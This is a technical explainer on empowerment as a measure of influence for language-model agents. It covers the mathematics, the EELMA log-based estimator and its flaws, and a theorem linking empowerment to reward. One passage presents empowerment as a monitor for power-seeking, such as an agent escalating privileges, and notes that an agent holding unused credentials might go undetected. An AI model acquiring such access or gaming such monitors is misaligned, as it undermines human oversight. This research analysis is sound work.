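# Measuring and training empowerment in language-model agents

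## What empowerment measures, and whose

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* proposed it as a general-purpose motive for simulated animals and robots, one that would rank situations without a separate scoring rule for every task. Since 2024, researchers have applied it to language models. Some estimate how much influence a model has over a website or a set of software tools, and treat the estimate as a sign of ability or of growing power. Others train coding assistants to increase the user's empowerment.

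The agents here are language models that act in several steps on an environment such as a website, a tool interface or a code editor. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) describes them in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state (in the paper's web-browsing tests, a simplified text version of the page) and takes an action, such as clicking a link, typing into a field or going back. The state then changes and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It depends on both the model and the prompt, which may hold instructions, a memory of earlier steps and the model's own reasoning. A trajectory is the logged sequence of observations and actions from one run.

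### Mutual information and channel capacity

Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an agent is on a homepage with links to four different pages and clicks one at random. Before seeing the click, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about the next page, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of four equally likely pages. Seeing the click removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the action and the next page is 2 bits.

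Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first years, give the formulas. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a variable Y is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). Write H(Y|X) for the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Then the mutual information is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Varied outcomes alone do not make the mutual information large. If four copies of a "random page" button replaced the four links, the next page would still have 2 bits of uncertainty, but knowing which button the agent pressed would remove none of it, so the mutual information would be zero.

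The 2005 definition also needs the idea of a channel. A sender puts a signal into a telephone line and a receiver gets a possibly garbled version. How much information arrives depends on the line and on which signals the sender tends to use. Channel capacity is the mutual information under the best possible choice of signals, so it describes the line alone. Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's body and surroundings as a line of this kind. The agent's next n actions are the signal that goes in, and the reading of its sensor n steps later is the signal that comes out. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

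E = max I(Aₙ ; Sₜ₊ₙ),

where Aₙ is the sequence of n actions from time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the later sensor reading, and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), a companion paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of an agent with a hundred possible actions and only one perceived result, which has zero empowerment. Where every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues summarized the resulting advice to an agent as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stand still can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its empowerment is 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits. Walls reduce the number of reachable cells. In a 10-by-10 maze, the one-step value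 ranged from 1 bit, in dead ends where the agent could only stay or leave, up to the full 2.32.

When outcomes are uncertain, the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum. It requires the probability of every outcome of every action sequence, which is feasible to obtain for a small maze but not for the open web.

### Potential and effective empowerment

The 2005 formula takes a maximum over all ways of acting, so it measures the most information an agent's actions could carry about future states. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this potential empowerment and contrasts it with effective empowerment, the information the actions do carry under the agent's actual behaviour. The distinction goes back to Capdepuy, who wrote of "actualized" empowerment. The name "effective" comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers,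 Ellis and colleagues, 2024).

On the homepage with four links, potential empowerment is 2 bits whatever the agent does, but effective empowerment depends on how the agent chooses. It is 2 bits if the agent picks at random and 0 if it always picks the same page, because an observer could already predict the click. An agent that opens one page 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time has about 1.36 bits. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. A hiker with high potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, with every trail available, while hikers with high effective empowerment walk down, each by a different trail.

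Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment when both are measured over the same actions and outcomes. As Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), potential empowerment is the maximum over a set of possible behaviours that includes the agent's actual behaviour.

The agent that always opens the same page scores zero even if that page is the right one, because the task is held fixed. If users ask for the four pages equally often and the agent always opens the page they want, its clicks carry 2 bits again. Effective empowerment can therefore reflect ability only when it is measured over a varied set of tasks. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals for this reason, though the calculation itself doesn't use the goals. Even with varied tasks, the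 obedient agent and the random clicker both score 2 bits on this homepage. Their scores should tend to differ on longer tasks, because a random clicker's later clicks erase the effect of its first.

A gap between effective empowerment and its maximum can point to options that an agent fails to use. Song and colleagues computed both in two text games: a 4-by-4 grid with movable boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks of different sizes among three rods. When they increased the number of boxes from four to seven and the number of disks from three to five, without changing the rules, effective empowerment fell relative to the maximum, and the agents' average reward also fell.

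Measuring real behaviour can mistake correlation for causation, though. Capacity assumes that someone can set the actions freely and observe what follows, which is why Klyubin and colleagues call it causal. Mutual information is symmetric and reflects any statistical link, including one that arises because a third factor drives both the action and the outcome. Salge and colleagues accept observed data as a basis for empowerment only if one can rule out such common causes. For a language-model agent, the task in its prompt is an obvious candidate. An agent instructed to find a refund form might open the help menu, close it and reach the form by another route. Opening the menu then predicts reaching the form without having caused it. The newer definitions compare actions taken in the same state, which removes the problem only as far as the state includes whatever influences the agent's choices.

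### The agent's empowerment and the person's

The measure has two different uses, depending on whose actions go into it. When it is applied to the agent, it can be used to evaluate the agent. Song and colleagues propose that empowerment should correlate with average reward across many goals spread over an environment. If so, evaluators could estimate an agent's general ability from its logs, without writing test tasks and marking the answers. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make a similar but smaller claim, that in a simulated maze with two arms, empowerment distinguished between agents they had built to have no, intermediate and high agency.

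The project by Song and colleagues began with more concern about risk. It started in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the project page, *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, presents empowerment as a way to measure the power of language-model agents and to detect when they seek more. Its example is an agent that obtains elevated system privileges. Such an agent can affect more future states, so its empowerment goes up even if nobody had listed privilege escalation as a warning sign. This is true of potential empowerment, but effective empowerment rises only once the agent uses the privileges, so an agent that acquired a password and didn't use it might show little change.

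A person's empowerment can serve as a target for training an assistant. The usual way to build an assistant is to infer what the person wants and help with that, which fails when the inference is wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the alternative with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that infers the wrong goal opens B. A robot that tries to raise the person's empowerment opens both B and C, without needing to know where the person is heading. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

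The test used a grid where a simulated person walked towards a goal that the assistant could not see. The person could not move the heavy blocks in the way, but the assistant could. With the person in the middle of the grid and a block on each side, goal inference worked perfectly when it had only two candidate goals and one was correct. It succeeded in 55% of trials when neither was correct, and in 50% when every cell was a candidate. It failed by moving a block onto the true goal. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for goal inference under ideal conditions. Assisting without inferring the goal is therefore more reliable when the assistant's guesses would be poor, but slower when they would be good.

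Four works extended the idea from grids to language models. In 2020, Du and colleagues showed that human empowerment could guide an assistant, and tested a rough version with real users landing a simulated spacecraft. That version simulated random futures and measured how widely the end points spread. In 2024, Myers and colleagues switched to effective empowerment and estimated it with neural networks trained on recorded behaviour. This let them move to harder grids and the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, though only with simulated people. Song and colleagues adapted that estimator to text in EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), which appeared in September 2025 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. In October 2025, Ellis, Myers and colleagues returned to human empowerment in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their method, Empower,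 trains a coding assistant to complete only predictable text and leave the decisions to the programmer.

### The choices behind a number

"Empowerment" can refer to several quantities. The main definitions differ in whose actions count, what counts as an outcome, how many actions to consider together, and how far ahead to look.

| Work | Whose actions | Which actions | Outcome | Look-ahead | Kind |
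|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klyubin and colleagues | The agent's | A sequence chosen in advance | Sensor reading | Fixed | Potential |
| Du and colleagues | A person's | A sequence chosen in advance | Final state | Fixed | Potential |
| Myers and colleagues | A person's | One action | A future state | Geometric | Effective |
| Song and colleagues | The agent's | One action | A future state, estimated from text | Geometric | Effective |
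| Ruiz-Serra and colleagues | A person's | A sequence that can react to events | The whole sequence of states | Fixed | Potential |

**Whose actions.** When a person and an assistant act on the same environment, each has an empowerment of their own. To compute the person's, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues fold the assistant's behaviour into the environment. The chance of the next state s′ after the person's action a is an average over what the assistant might do at the same moment:

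p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the assistant's actions b, and π is the assistant's policy. The score therefore belongs to a person together with a particular assistant. A writer whose editing software overwrites every change has no empowerment over the text, and the same writer with better software has plenty. Someone must also decide which person to empower. Myers and colleagues assume there is only one, and point out that their method could as easily serve a single chosen individual, or, with a change of sign, reduce the empowerment of a political opponent.

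**States or observations.** The original definition uses only what the agent perceives. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or right hand. The two actions are the same if the outcome is only the page on view, but different if it includes the feel of the moving hand. On the open grid, five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. Adding a box that the agent could push and see raised it to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the box's final position now counted as part of the outcome. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits.

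Song and colleagues instead define empowerment over the underlying states, to capture an agent's true influence, but they can estimate it only from text observations. Another option is to count only part of the state, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does with a "sensor", a matrix that selects the components of the future an agent should care about. Without such a selection, one bit of control over the sort order of a product list counts as much as one bit of control over a payment. The main rival measure, goal attainment, starts from the probability that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it.

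The early work considered whole sequences of actions that the agent picks in advance and carries out without feedback, known as open-loop control. Salge and colleagues defend this approach because it drastically simplifies the mathematics. It suits a maze better than a website, where each page determines which links come next. In closed-loop control, later actions can respond to earlier results, and the capacity is at least as high because the agent can ignore the feedback. Myers and colleagues and Song and colleagues instead take a single action, let the usual behaviour continue afterwards, and measure how much information that action gives about the outcome. A single choice among five actions can carry at most 2.32 bits, however far its consequences reach, so these scores cannot be compared with the 5.93 bits of a five-step plan.

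**How far ahead.** A fixed look-ahead of n steps ignores everything before and after step n. The newer work draws the look-ahead at random from a geometric distribution, in which the chance of looking exactly k steps ahead is (1 − γ)γᵏ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and larger values put more weight on the distant future. At γ = 0.9, the value that Song and colleagues used to calculate maximum empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi, the average look-ahead is 9 steps. A little over half of the draws fall within 6 steps, and about one in nine goes beyond 20. If s* is the state at the randomly chosen moment, effective empowerment is

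E = average over visited states sₜ of I(aₜ ; s* | sₜ).

Myers and colleagues sum the same information term over the run, discounting later steps, so that an assistant gets credit for help now that gives the person influence later.

A very low or very high γ can hide real influence. Typing a correct password changes one field on a page, and the consequences come only after the agent submits the form and starts to use the account, so a very short look-ahead would miss them. With a very long look-ahead, the measured influence of any single action shrinks towards zero in environments where every state stays within reach, because the distant future looks much the same whatever the agent does now.

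## Estimating empowerment from an agent's text logs

Effective empowerment depends on how much an action changes the probabilities of later states. In a small game, a researcher can find those probabilities by counting. EELMA trains small neural networks on recordings of an agent to learn which later observations tend to follow which situations and actions, and uses the networks' scores instead of counts. It needs no access to the agent or its environment beyond those recordings.

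For a current state s, an action a and a later state s*, the quantity to estimate is

log₂ [ P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s) ].

The numerator is the probability of the later state after this action. The denominator is the probability of that later state when the agent acts as usual from the same starting state. The pointwise score is positive if the action made the later state more likely and negative if it made it less likely. Effective empowerment is the average of this score over the agent's states, actions and later states.

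Suppose a page has two links and the agent clicks each half the time. Each link leads to its own page with probability 0.9 and to the other link's page with probability 0.1. Before the click, each page has a probability of 0.5. A click that leads to the link's own page therefore scores log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits, and a click that leads to the other page scores log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.322 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits. Fully reliable links would give 1 bit, so a 10% error rate removes almost half of the information.

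### Why counting fails on text

Counting works if the same states recur in the logs and a program can recognize them. Recognition often fails with text because the same state can be worded in different ways. In an example from Song and colleagues, "agent is located at x=2,y=1" and "agent stands at x,y=2,1" describe the same position, but a program that compares the strings treats them as two states.

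The resulting estimate can be too high or too low. In the two-link example, suppose the starting page always looks the same, but the pages behind the links show a new timestamp on every visit. Each later observation then occurs only once in the logs, after one click. It appears to identify that click perfectly, so counting gives 1 bit instead of 0.531. If the starting page also shows a new timestamp on every visit, each version of it appears once, with one recorded click. The logs then show no variation in the action for any given starting page, so counting gives 0 bits.

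### From logs to scores

EELMA starts from trajectories recorded under many goals. In Gridworld, a text game in which the agent walks around a small grid with boxes, the goal was a randomly chosen free square. In the Tower of Hanoi with four disks, the starting position and the goal were each chosen at random from the 81 possible arrangements. WebArena, a benchmark made of simulated websites, had too few tasks, so Song and colleagues used a language model to write more. The trajectories from these extra tasks helped train the estimator but did not count towards the agents' success scores.

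Without varied goals, an agent might always take the same action in a given state. P(s* | s, a) and P(s* | s) would then be equal, and the score would be zero.

The method samples triples from each trajectory. Each triple contains the observation and action at one step and an observation from later in the same trajectory. The number of steps between the two observations follows a geometric distribution.

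An embedding model then turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, which could let the method treat two wordings of the same state alike. Song and colleagues used a small model called E5 for the games and a Jina model, which accepts longer texts, for web pages. A trainable layer compresses each vector to 32 numbers.

Two further networks produce the vectors that EELMA compares. One, φ, processes the current observation, either alone or added to the action. The other, ψ, processes the later observation. The dot product of their outputs, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, gives two scores:

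- f(s, a, s*) = φ(s, a) · ψ(s*), which uses the action
- g(s, s*) = φ(s) · ψ(s*), which does not.

InfoNCE trains both scores as a multiple-choice test. For each current observation and action, the candidates are the 256 later observations in a training batch. One of them really did follow, and the others are "negatives" from other trajectories. The probability that the model assigns to candidate j is

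exp f(s, a, s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp f(s, a, s*ₖ),

and training increases this probability for the true candidate. The same test without the action trains g.

Getting the answer right requires more than knowing which observations are common after the action. A website's homepage may be common after every action, which makes it weak evidence of a match. An error message that is rare overall but frequent after this particular action is much stronger evidence. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds for each candidate are proportional to P(s* | s, a)/P(s*), where P(s*) is how common the observation is among all later observations in the logs. The best possible scores are therefore

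f(s, a, s*) = log [ P(s* | s, a) / P(s*) ] + c₁

g(s, s*) = log [ P(s* | s) / P(s*) ] + c₂.

The terms c₁ and c₂ appear because adding the same number to all 256 candidates' scores leaves every probability in the test unchanged.

### Subtracting the scores

The last step subtracts g from f for each triple and averages the differences:

f − g = log [ P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s) ] + c₁ − c₂.

The P(s*) terms cancel because both scores divide by the same overall frequency. In the two-link example, suppose one destination page makes up 5% of all later observations in the logs. After a click on the link to that page, the score with the action is log₂(0.9/0.05) = 4.170 bits and the score without it is log₂(0.5/0.05) = 3.322 bits. If the page makes up 20% of later observations, the scores fall to 2.170 and 1.322 bits. The difference is 0.848 bits in both cases, so the page's overall frequency does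 not affect the measured influence of the click.

The score with the action would, on its own, greatly overestimate the action's contribution. An agent that is reading a forum will probably still be on the forum three steps later, whatever it clicks. The current page alone predicts this, and subtracting g removes that part of the score. In terms of mutual information, the state and action together give I(s, a ; s*), the state alone gives I(s ; s*), and the difference is the action's contribution, I(a ; s* | s). The networks use natural logarithms, so dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts the result to bits.

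Averaging over all triples gives one score for the agent. Averaging over only the triples that start from one state, or that contain one kind of action, gives a score for that state or kind of action.

Any error in c₁ − c₂ shifts the estimate by the same amount. If f is 0.1 bits too high for every triple in the two-link example, the estimate is 0.631 bits instead of 0.531. If f is 0.6 bits too low, the estimate is −0.069 bits, which is impossible because mutual information can't be negative. Errors in the two scores cancel only if they are equal.

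### Checks against direct counts

In the two games, the states are few enough to count, so Song and colleagues could compare EELMA with direct estimates. They recorded 800 trajectories, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent in Gridworld and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Tower of Hanoi. Gridworld had three versions on a 5-by-5 grid. Immovable boxes confined the agent to two squares in one version and left it a way out in another. In the third, boxes surrounded the agent, but it could move them.

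The estimates settled at the directly counted values within about 10,000 training steps. Empowerment was lowest under confinement, higher with the open route, and highest with movable boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, arrangements with all the disks on one rod scored lower than arrangements with the disks spread out, as expected, since a single stack allows only two legal moves and every other arrangement allows three. Among individual actions, legal moves scored higher than illegal ones, which leave the game unchanged.

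EELMA's estimates correlated strongly with the direct estimates across states. Correlation is a good test of whether EELMA can find the most influential states, but it doesn't detect a constant error, because adding 0.2 bits to every EELMA estimate leaves the correlation unchanged.

The root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of the difference and gives extra weight to large misses, does detect such shifts. It was 0.056 bits in Gridworld and 0.158 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Average empowerment by direct counting was only 0.134 bits in Gridworld and 0.295 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, so the typical error for a single state was about 40% to 55% of the average. The estimated averages were closer to the counted ones, at 0.149 and 0.223 bits.

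Song and colleagues tested whether embeddings can handle varied wording by having a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, paraphrase the game states. They estimated empowerment from the paraphrases using both EELMA and counting, and used direct counts on the original states as the reference. All values are in bits.

| Method and text | Gridworld: error per state | Gridworld: average | Hanoi: error per state | Hanoi: average |
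|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, original | reference | 0.134 | reference | 0.295 |
| EELMA, original | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.158 | 0.223 |
| Counting, paraphrased | 0.302 | 0.011 | 0.438 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, paraphrased | 0.048 | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.025 |

In Gridworld, paraphrasing reduced the average estimate from counting almost to zero, while EELMA's estimate hardly changed and had about a sixth of the error. The test was fairly easy, though, because the paraphrasing prompt required the model to keep all the coordinates, which defined the state, exactly as given.

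The Tower of Hanoi results conflict. On paraphrased text, EELMA's root-mean-square error per state was 0.127 bits, against 0.438 for counting, which suggests that it did well. Yet its average estimate fell to 0.025 bits when the reference was 0.295, an error of 0.270 bits and further off than counting. A root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the error in the average, so the two results cannot both be right if they weight the states equally. Song and colleagues acknowledge that EELMA "degrades substantially" in this game and suggest that the paraphrases may not have preserved the states well. One paraphrase described a stack of disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 as "'quadruple', 'third', 'pair', and 'first'". The evidence that EELMA is robust to wording therefore comes mainly from Gridworld.

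Another comparison tested whether a language model could judge empowerment from a description. Gemini 2.5 Flash received a definition of empowerment and statistics about each state, and its scores were 10 to 25 times the direct estimates. This gap is weak evidence about the model's judgement, because Gemini had to give a score from 0 to 10 instead of a number of bits. The definition in the prompt was also of potential empowerment, while the direct estimates were of effective empowerment.

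EELMA takes little compute compared with running the agents. Training took about four hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest open model in the study, took about 24 hours on four A100s to generate 1,600 Gridworld trajectories and 12 hours to generate 800 for the Tower of Hanoi. On WebArena, EELMA added about 5% overhead to collecting trajectories. Estimates stabilized with about half of the full dataset, although more complex environments or longer tasks could need more data.

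### Choosing and training the encoder

The embedding model, or encoder, determines which differences between texts the later networks can use. Song and colleagues compared three encoders on the paraphrased Gridworld. E5-Small, with 33 million parameters, had an error of 0.054 bits, and E5-Base, with 110 million, had an error of 0.045. The smallest, MiniLM, with 22 million, had the lowest error at 0.034, so encoder size alone does not reliably predict accuracy.

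How much of the encoder Song and colleagues trained mattered more. With E5-Small frozen, the error was 0.107 bits, about 80% of the average empowerment in the game. LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added parameters, cut the error to 0.056 bits. When they retrained the last two layers or the whole encoder, training collapsed. They recommend LoRA as the default, but note that other settings might have prevented the collapse.

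These comparisons were possible because direct counts gave the right answer. Real websites have no such reference, so an evaluator who tries several encoders cannot tell which estimate is closest. Even with the same encoder, estimates vary by chance between training runs. Three runs on o3's logs from WebArena's shopping site gave 0.60, 0.58 and 0.48 bits.

### Free terms and the number of negatives

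The unknown terms c₁ and c₂ are a more basic problem. Song and colleagues include them when describing the two scores but omit them from the formula for the final average. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues prove in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) that InfoNCE leaves such a term undetermined however many candidates the test includes. They conclude that its scores are unsuitable for calculating mutual information directly. The term can also vary with the input that the candidates have to match, as *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes. In EELMA, c₁ can vary with the state and action, and c₂ with the state, so a difference in score between two actions could come partly from these unknown terms.

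These errors need not be large. Both scores share the network ψ, and in the games the errors' average effect must have been modest, because EELMA's averages on the original text were within 0.02 bits of the count in Gridworld and about 0.07 in the Tower of Hanoi. For other environments, an evaluator could try to measure c₁. The ratio P(s* | s, a)/P(s*) must average exactly 1 over later observations drawn at random from the logs, so if exp f averages some other value, the logarithm of that value is c₁. However, rare, very high scores can dominate this average and make it unstable. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of instability in estimators that depend on the same average.

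Ryu and colleagues propose a modified training method, InfoNCE-anchor, which adds a "none of these" answer and sometimes presents a list without the true candidate. Because the extra answer has a fixed weight, raising all the other scores together changes their odds against it, so training can determine the scores completely. In their tests, this method gave the most accurate estimates of mutual information. EELMA's published training objective does not include a "none of these" answer.

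The number of negatives also limits the estimate. Poole and colleagues proved that the InfoNCE objective, the average that training maximizes, is a lower bound on mutual information and cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 8 bits for 256 candidates. The objective also falls short when the true value is within this limit. Ryu and colleagues calculate that for a true value of 2 bits, it reaches at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 bits with 64.

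EELMA avoids the 8-bit limit because it reports the difference between scores instead of the value of the objective. For the same reason, its output is not a lower bound, although Song and colleagues describe it as one. In Gridworld, its estimate was slightly above the direct count. Adding negatives would not solve the problem of the free terms, and Poole and colleagues note that the ideal scores do not depend on the number of negatives.

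### Negative estimates

Empowerment cannot be negative, but EELMA's estimates sometimes are. In a login experiment, the estimates for invalid attempts to type a username or password averaged about −0.1 bits. Song and colleagues explain that limited data or approximation errors can make the estimated ratio too low.

A negative pointwise score is normal, like the −2.322 bits for a stray click. But the average score over everything that can follow even a single action should not be negative, because the true average measures how far that action shifts the probabilities from their usual values, and the smallest possible shift is zero.

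With few observations, the average can be negative by chance. In the two-link example, ten clicks average below zero if three or more go astray, which happens about 7% of the time. For a hundred clicks, at least 27 would have to go astray, which almost never happens. If the average stays negative over hundreds of actions, the more likely cause is errors in the scores themselves, possibly from the free terms. Equally large errors in the positive direction are harder to notice because they look like genuine influence.

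### Goals hidden in the observations

Song and colleagues describe their measure as goal-agnostic, and their formulas contain no goals, but a goal can still enter through the text. The observation templates for the Tower of Hanoi and WebArena include the goal, and the published algorithm has no step that removes it before embedding. In Gridworld, the goal appears in the initial instructions, and each observation lists only the positions of the agent and the boxes.

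Leaving the goal in the text changes what the estimate measures. An agent that always opens whichever of four pages the user asks for scores 2 bits if the request is hidden from the estimator, but 0 if the observation includes the request, because the click is then predictable. The measure would then give lower scores to agents that follow instructions consistently than to agents that waver between ways of doing the same task.

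Removing the goal text brings back the problem of common causes, because the goal still affects both the action and the outcome but is no longer part of the recorded state. Either choice distorts the estimate, so an evaluator would ideally report it both with and without the goal text. EELMA's average was below the direct count in the Tower of Hanoi and slightly above it in Gridworld. This is consistent with goal text lowering the estimate, but the games differ in many other ways.

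The WebArena template also repeats the agent's previous action. If the estimator's input includes that line, even a click that did nothing would count as influence, because the next observation records the click.

### Estimating what the agent could do

EELMA measures the influence an agent had under its recorded behaviour. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, October 2026) instead estimates potential empowerment from recordings. It studies simulated robots and mazes, with the aim of identifying places worth exploring.

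The method replaces single actions with "skills". A skill is a number from 1 to 50 that the method gives to a learned policy, and the policy behaves differently depending on the number. The numbers mean nothing at first. Training changes the policy so that different skills lead to different future states, and the empowerment of a state is the highest mutual information it can achieve between the skill and the future:

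E(s) = max I(z ; s* | s),

where z is the skill and the maximum runs over policies. With 50 equally likely skills, the value cannot exceed log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits.

Nobody has ever run these skills, so the recordings do not show directly where they lead. Garg and colleagues solve this with temporal-difference learning, which builds long-range predictions out of single steps. The distribution of future states after an action consists of the current state, with weight 1 − γ, plus γ times the distribution of futures from the next state:

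P(s* | s, a, z) = (1 − γ) · [1 if s* = s, otherwise 0] + γ · average over s′ of P(s* | s′, z).

Each recorded step gives the next state s′, and the model predicts what happens after it. If one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, the method can predict a skill that goes from A to C. EELMA pairs observations only within a run, so it would never sample C as a later observation for A. A penalty keeps the learned policy close to the recorded actions, because predictions about behaviour far outside the data would be unreliable.

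The resulting maps look sensible. In a game where a four-legged robot pushes a ball, estimated empowerment is highest next to the ball and drops when the robot kicks it away. In a maze, it is highest at the junctions and low in dead ends. It collapses at the entrance to a teleporter with a random exit. Garg and colleagues judged the maps by eye because computing the true maximum is infeasible in continuous environments, which makes this weaker evidence than EELMA's comparison with direct counts.

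They also adapted EELMA to continuous actions as a baseline. The adaptation subtracts two scores in the same way, but it is trained to make a separate yes-or-no classification of each pair. This training leaves the same constant in both scores, so the subtraction cancels it. The baseline's maps were noisy and showed only the broad trends. However, the baseline estimates influence under the recorded behaviour, while the expected pattern, with peaks at junctions and near the ball, reflects what the agent could do. The poor match therefore does not show that the subtraction failed.

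One failure of the new method shows how much the empowerment in recorded behaviour can differ from what an agent could do. In one set of short soccer recordings, the robot almost always dribbled when it was near the ball. When Garg and colleagues set the penalty for departing from the data ten times higher than usual, the learned policy also dribbled near the ball, whichever skill it received. The map then showed low empowerment there, where it should have been highest. That would have been a reasonable measure of the recorded behaviour, but it was badly wrong about what the robot could do. They found that the method gave good estimates only when the penalty was within a roughly tenfold range.

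As a practical test, Garg and colleagues checked whether the estimates helped robots learn new tasks. They rewarded a learning agent for taking actions that led through high-empowerment states, and compared it with the same agent without the bonus. Success improved in five of nine combinations of task and dataset, and was about the same in the other four. They chose the best of several bonus sizes for each combination, which favours the method somewhat. The gains suggest that the estimates contain useful information about where to explore, though they could be useful for that even if their values in bits were wrong.

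Garg and colleagues did not test the method on text. Their policies choose continuous movements, such as the forces in a robot's joints, whereas a language-model agent would need a policy that selects or writes text. The method would also need logs that cover the relevant possibilities. If no logged run opened an administrator's settings page, the logs would contain no evidence of what an agent could do there.

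## Does the estimate track how well agents perform?

Empowerment can replace test scores only if agents with more influence also complete more tasks. Song and colleagues support this link with a theorem and with experiments on two text games, four simulated websites and two customer-service settings. In the games, empowerment and reward rose and fell together. On the websites, the agreement was weaker and depended on a penalty for slow success. In one customer-service setting, smaller models scored higher than larger ones.

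### A minimum for average reward

The theorem comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, where it concerns a person and an assistant. Song and colleagues dropped the assistant and put the language-model agent in the person's place. For a long enough look-ahead, the theorem states that

√E ≤ (β/e) · J.

E is effective empowerment, here summed over a whole run with later steps counting for less. J is the agent's expected discounted reward, averaged over all the goals it might have. The constant e is about 2.718, and β measures how strongly the agent prefers better actions. The theorem assumes that the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is the reward it can expect after that action. If one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, the agent picks the better action 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at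 β = 5.

Rearranging the inequality shows that average reward J is at least (e/β) · √E. If β is 5 and E is 0.5 nats, average reward must be at least 0.38 out of a possible 1. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.

The proof first lets the look-ahead grow until the distant future no longer depends directly on any single action. The distant future still depends on how the agent generally behaves, which depends on its goal. An action can therefore carry information about the distant future only by revealing the goal, so the actions carry at most as much information about the future as about the goal. An agent with a low β acts almost at random whatever its goal is, so its actions reveal little about the goal. If all values lie between 0 and 1, this information is at most (β/e)². Multiplying this limit by the square of the expected reward gives the theorem.

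The first step changes what E measures. An action can reveal the goal without causing anything, as when an agent opens and closes a help menu on its way to a refund form. So with a long enough look-ahead, the theorem is about how well actions reveal goals, and a high E no longer implies much control.

The last step of the proof is doubtful. It relies on the fact that no value exceeds 1, but this only supports a limit of (β/e)², without the reward term. Suppose an agent with β = 1 chooses once between two options, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the goal determines which is which, with both cases equally likely. The agent picks the better option 73% of the time, so its average reward is 0.73 and its choice carries 0.111 nats of information about the goal. This is within (β/e)², which is 0.135, but exceeds (β/e)² × 0.73², which is 0.072. The theorem's other conditions might rule such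 cases out, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

### The assumptions on a website

The theorem also assumes that the rewards are uniformly distributed, that every state is reachable, and that the agent is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning it chooses by the exponential rule above. A web agent fits all three assumptions poorly.

Uniform rewards mean that every way of dividing a fixed total reward among the states is equally likely, so no state is a more probable goal than any other. Real tasks are concentrated on a few kinds of result. In one task from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, the agent has to find the price range of a Canon photo printer in an online shop. Nobody asks an agent to leave a search box half filled in, though that is also a state. Some tasks, including the printer task, leave the site unchanged and end when the agent gives its answer in a "stop" action, after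 which there are no more observations. Two agents could therefore visit the same pages and have the same estimated empowerment, but give different answers and get opposite rewards.

Reachability fails when a step is permanent, such as deleting a file or sending a message. In the two-option example, suppose the choice leads to one of two final pages that the agent can never leave. The action then determines the future completely, so E is 0.693 nats and √E is 0.83, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.27. This example satisfies the assumption as written, because both pages are reachable from the start, but the proof requires every state to remain reachable.

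A Boltzmann-rational agent can make mistakes, but it never prefers a worse action to a better one. Language models have systematic habits that break this rule, such as repeating a command that has just failed. The minimum reward also depends on β, which is part of the constant. At β = 10, the minimum in the earlier example falls from 0.38 to 0.19. An evaluator who doesn't know each agent's β therefore cannot tell which of two agents has the higher minimum.

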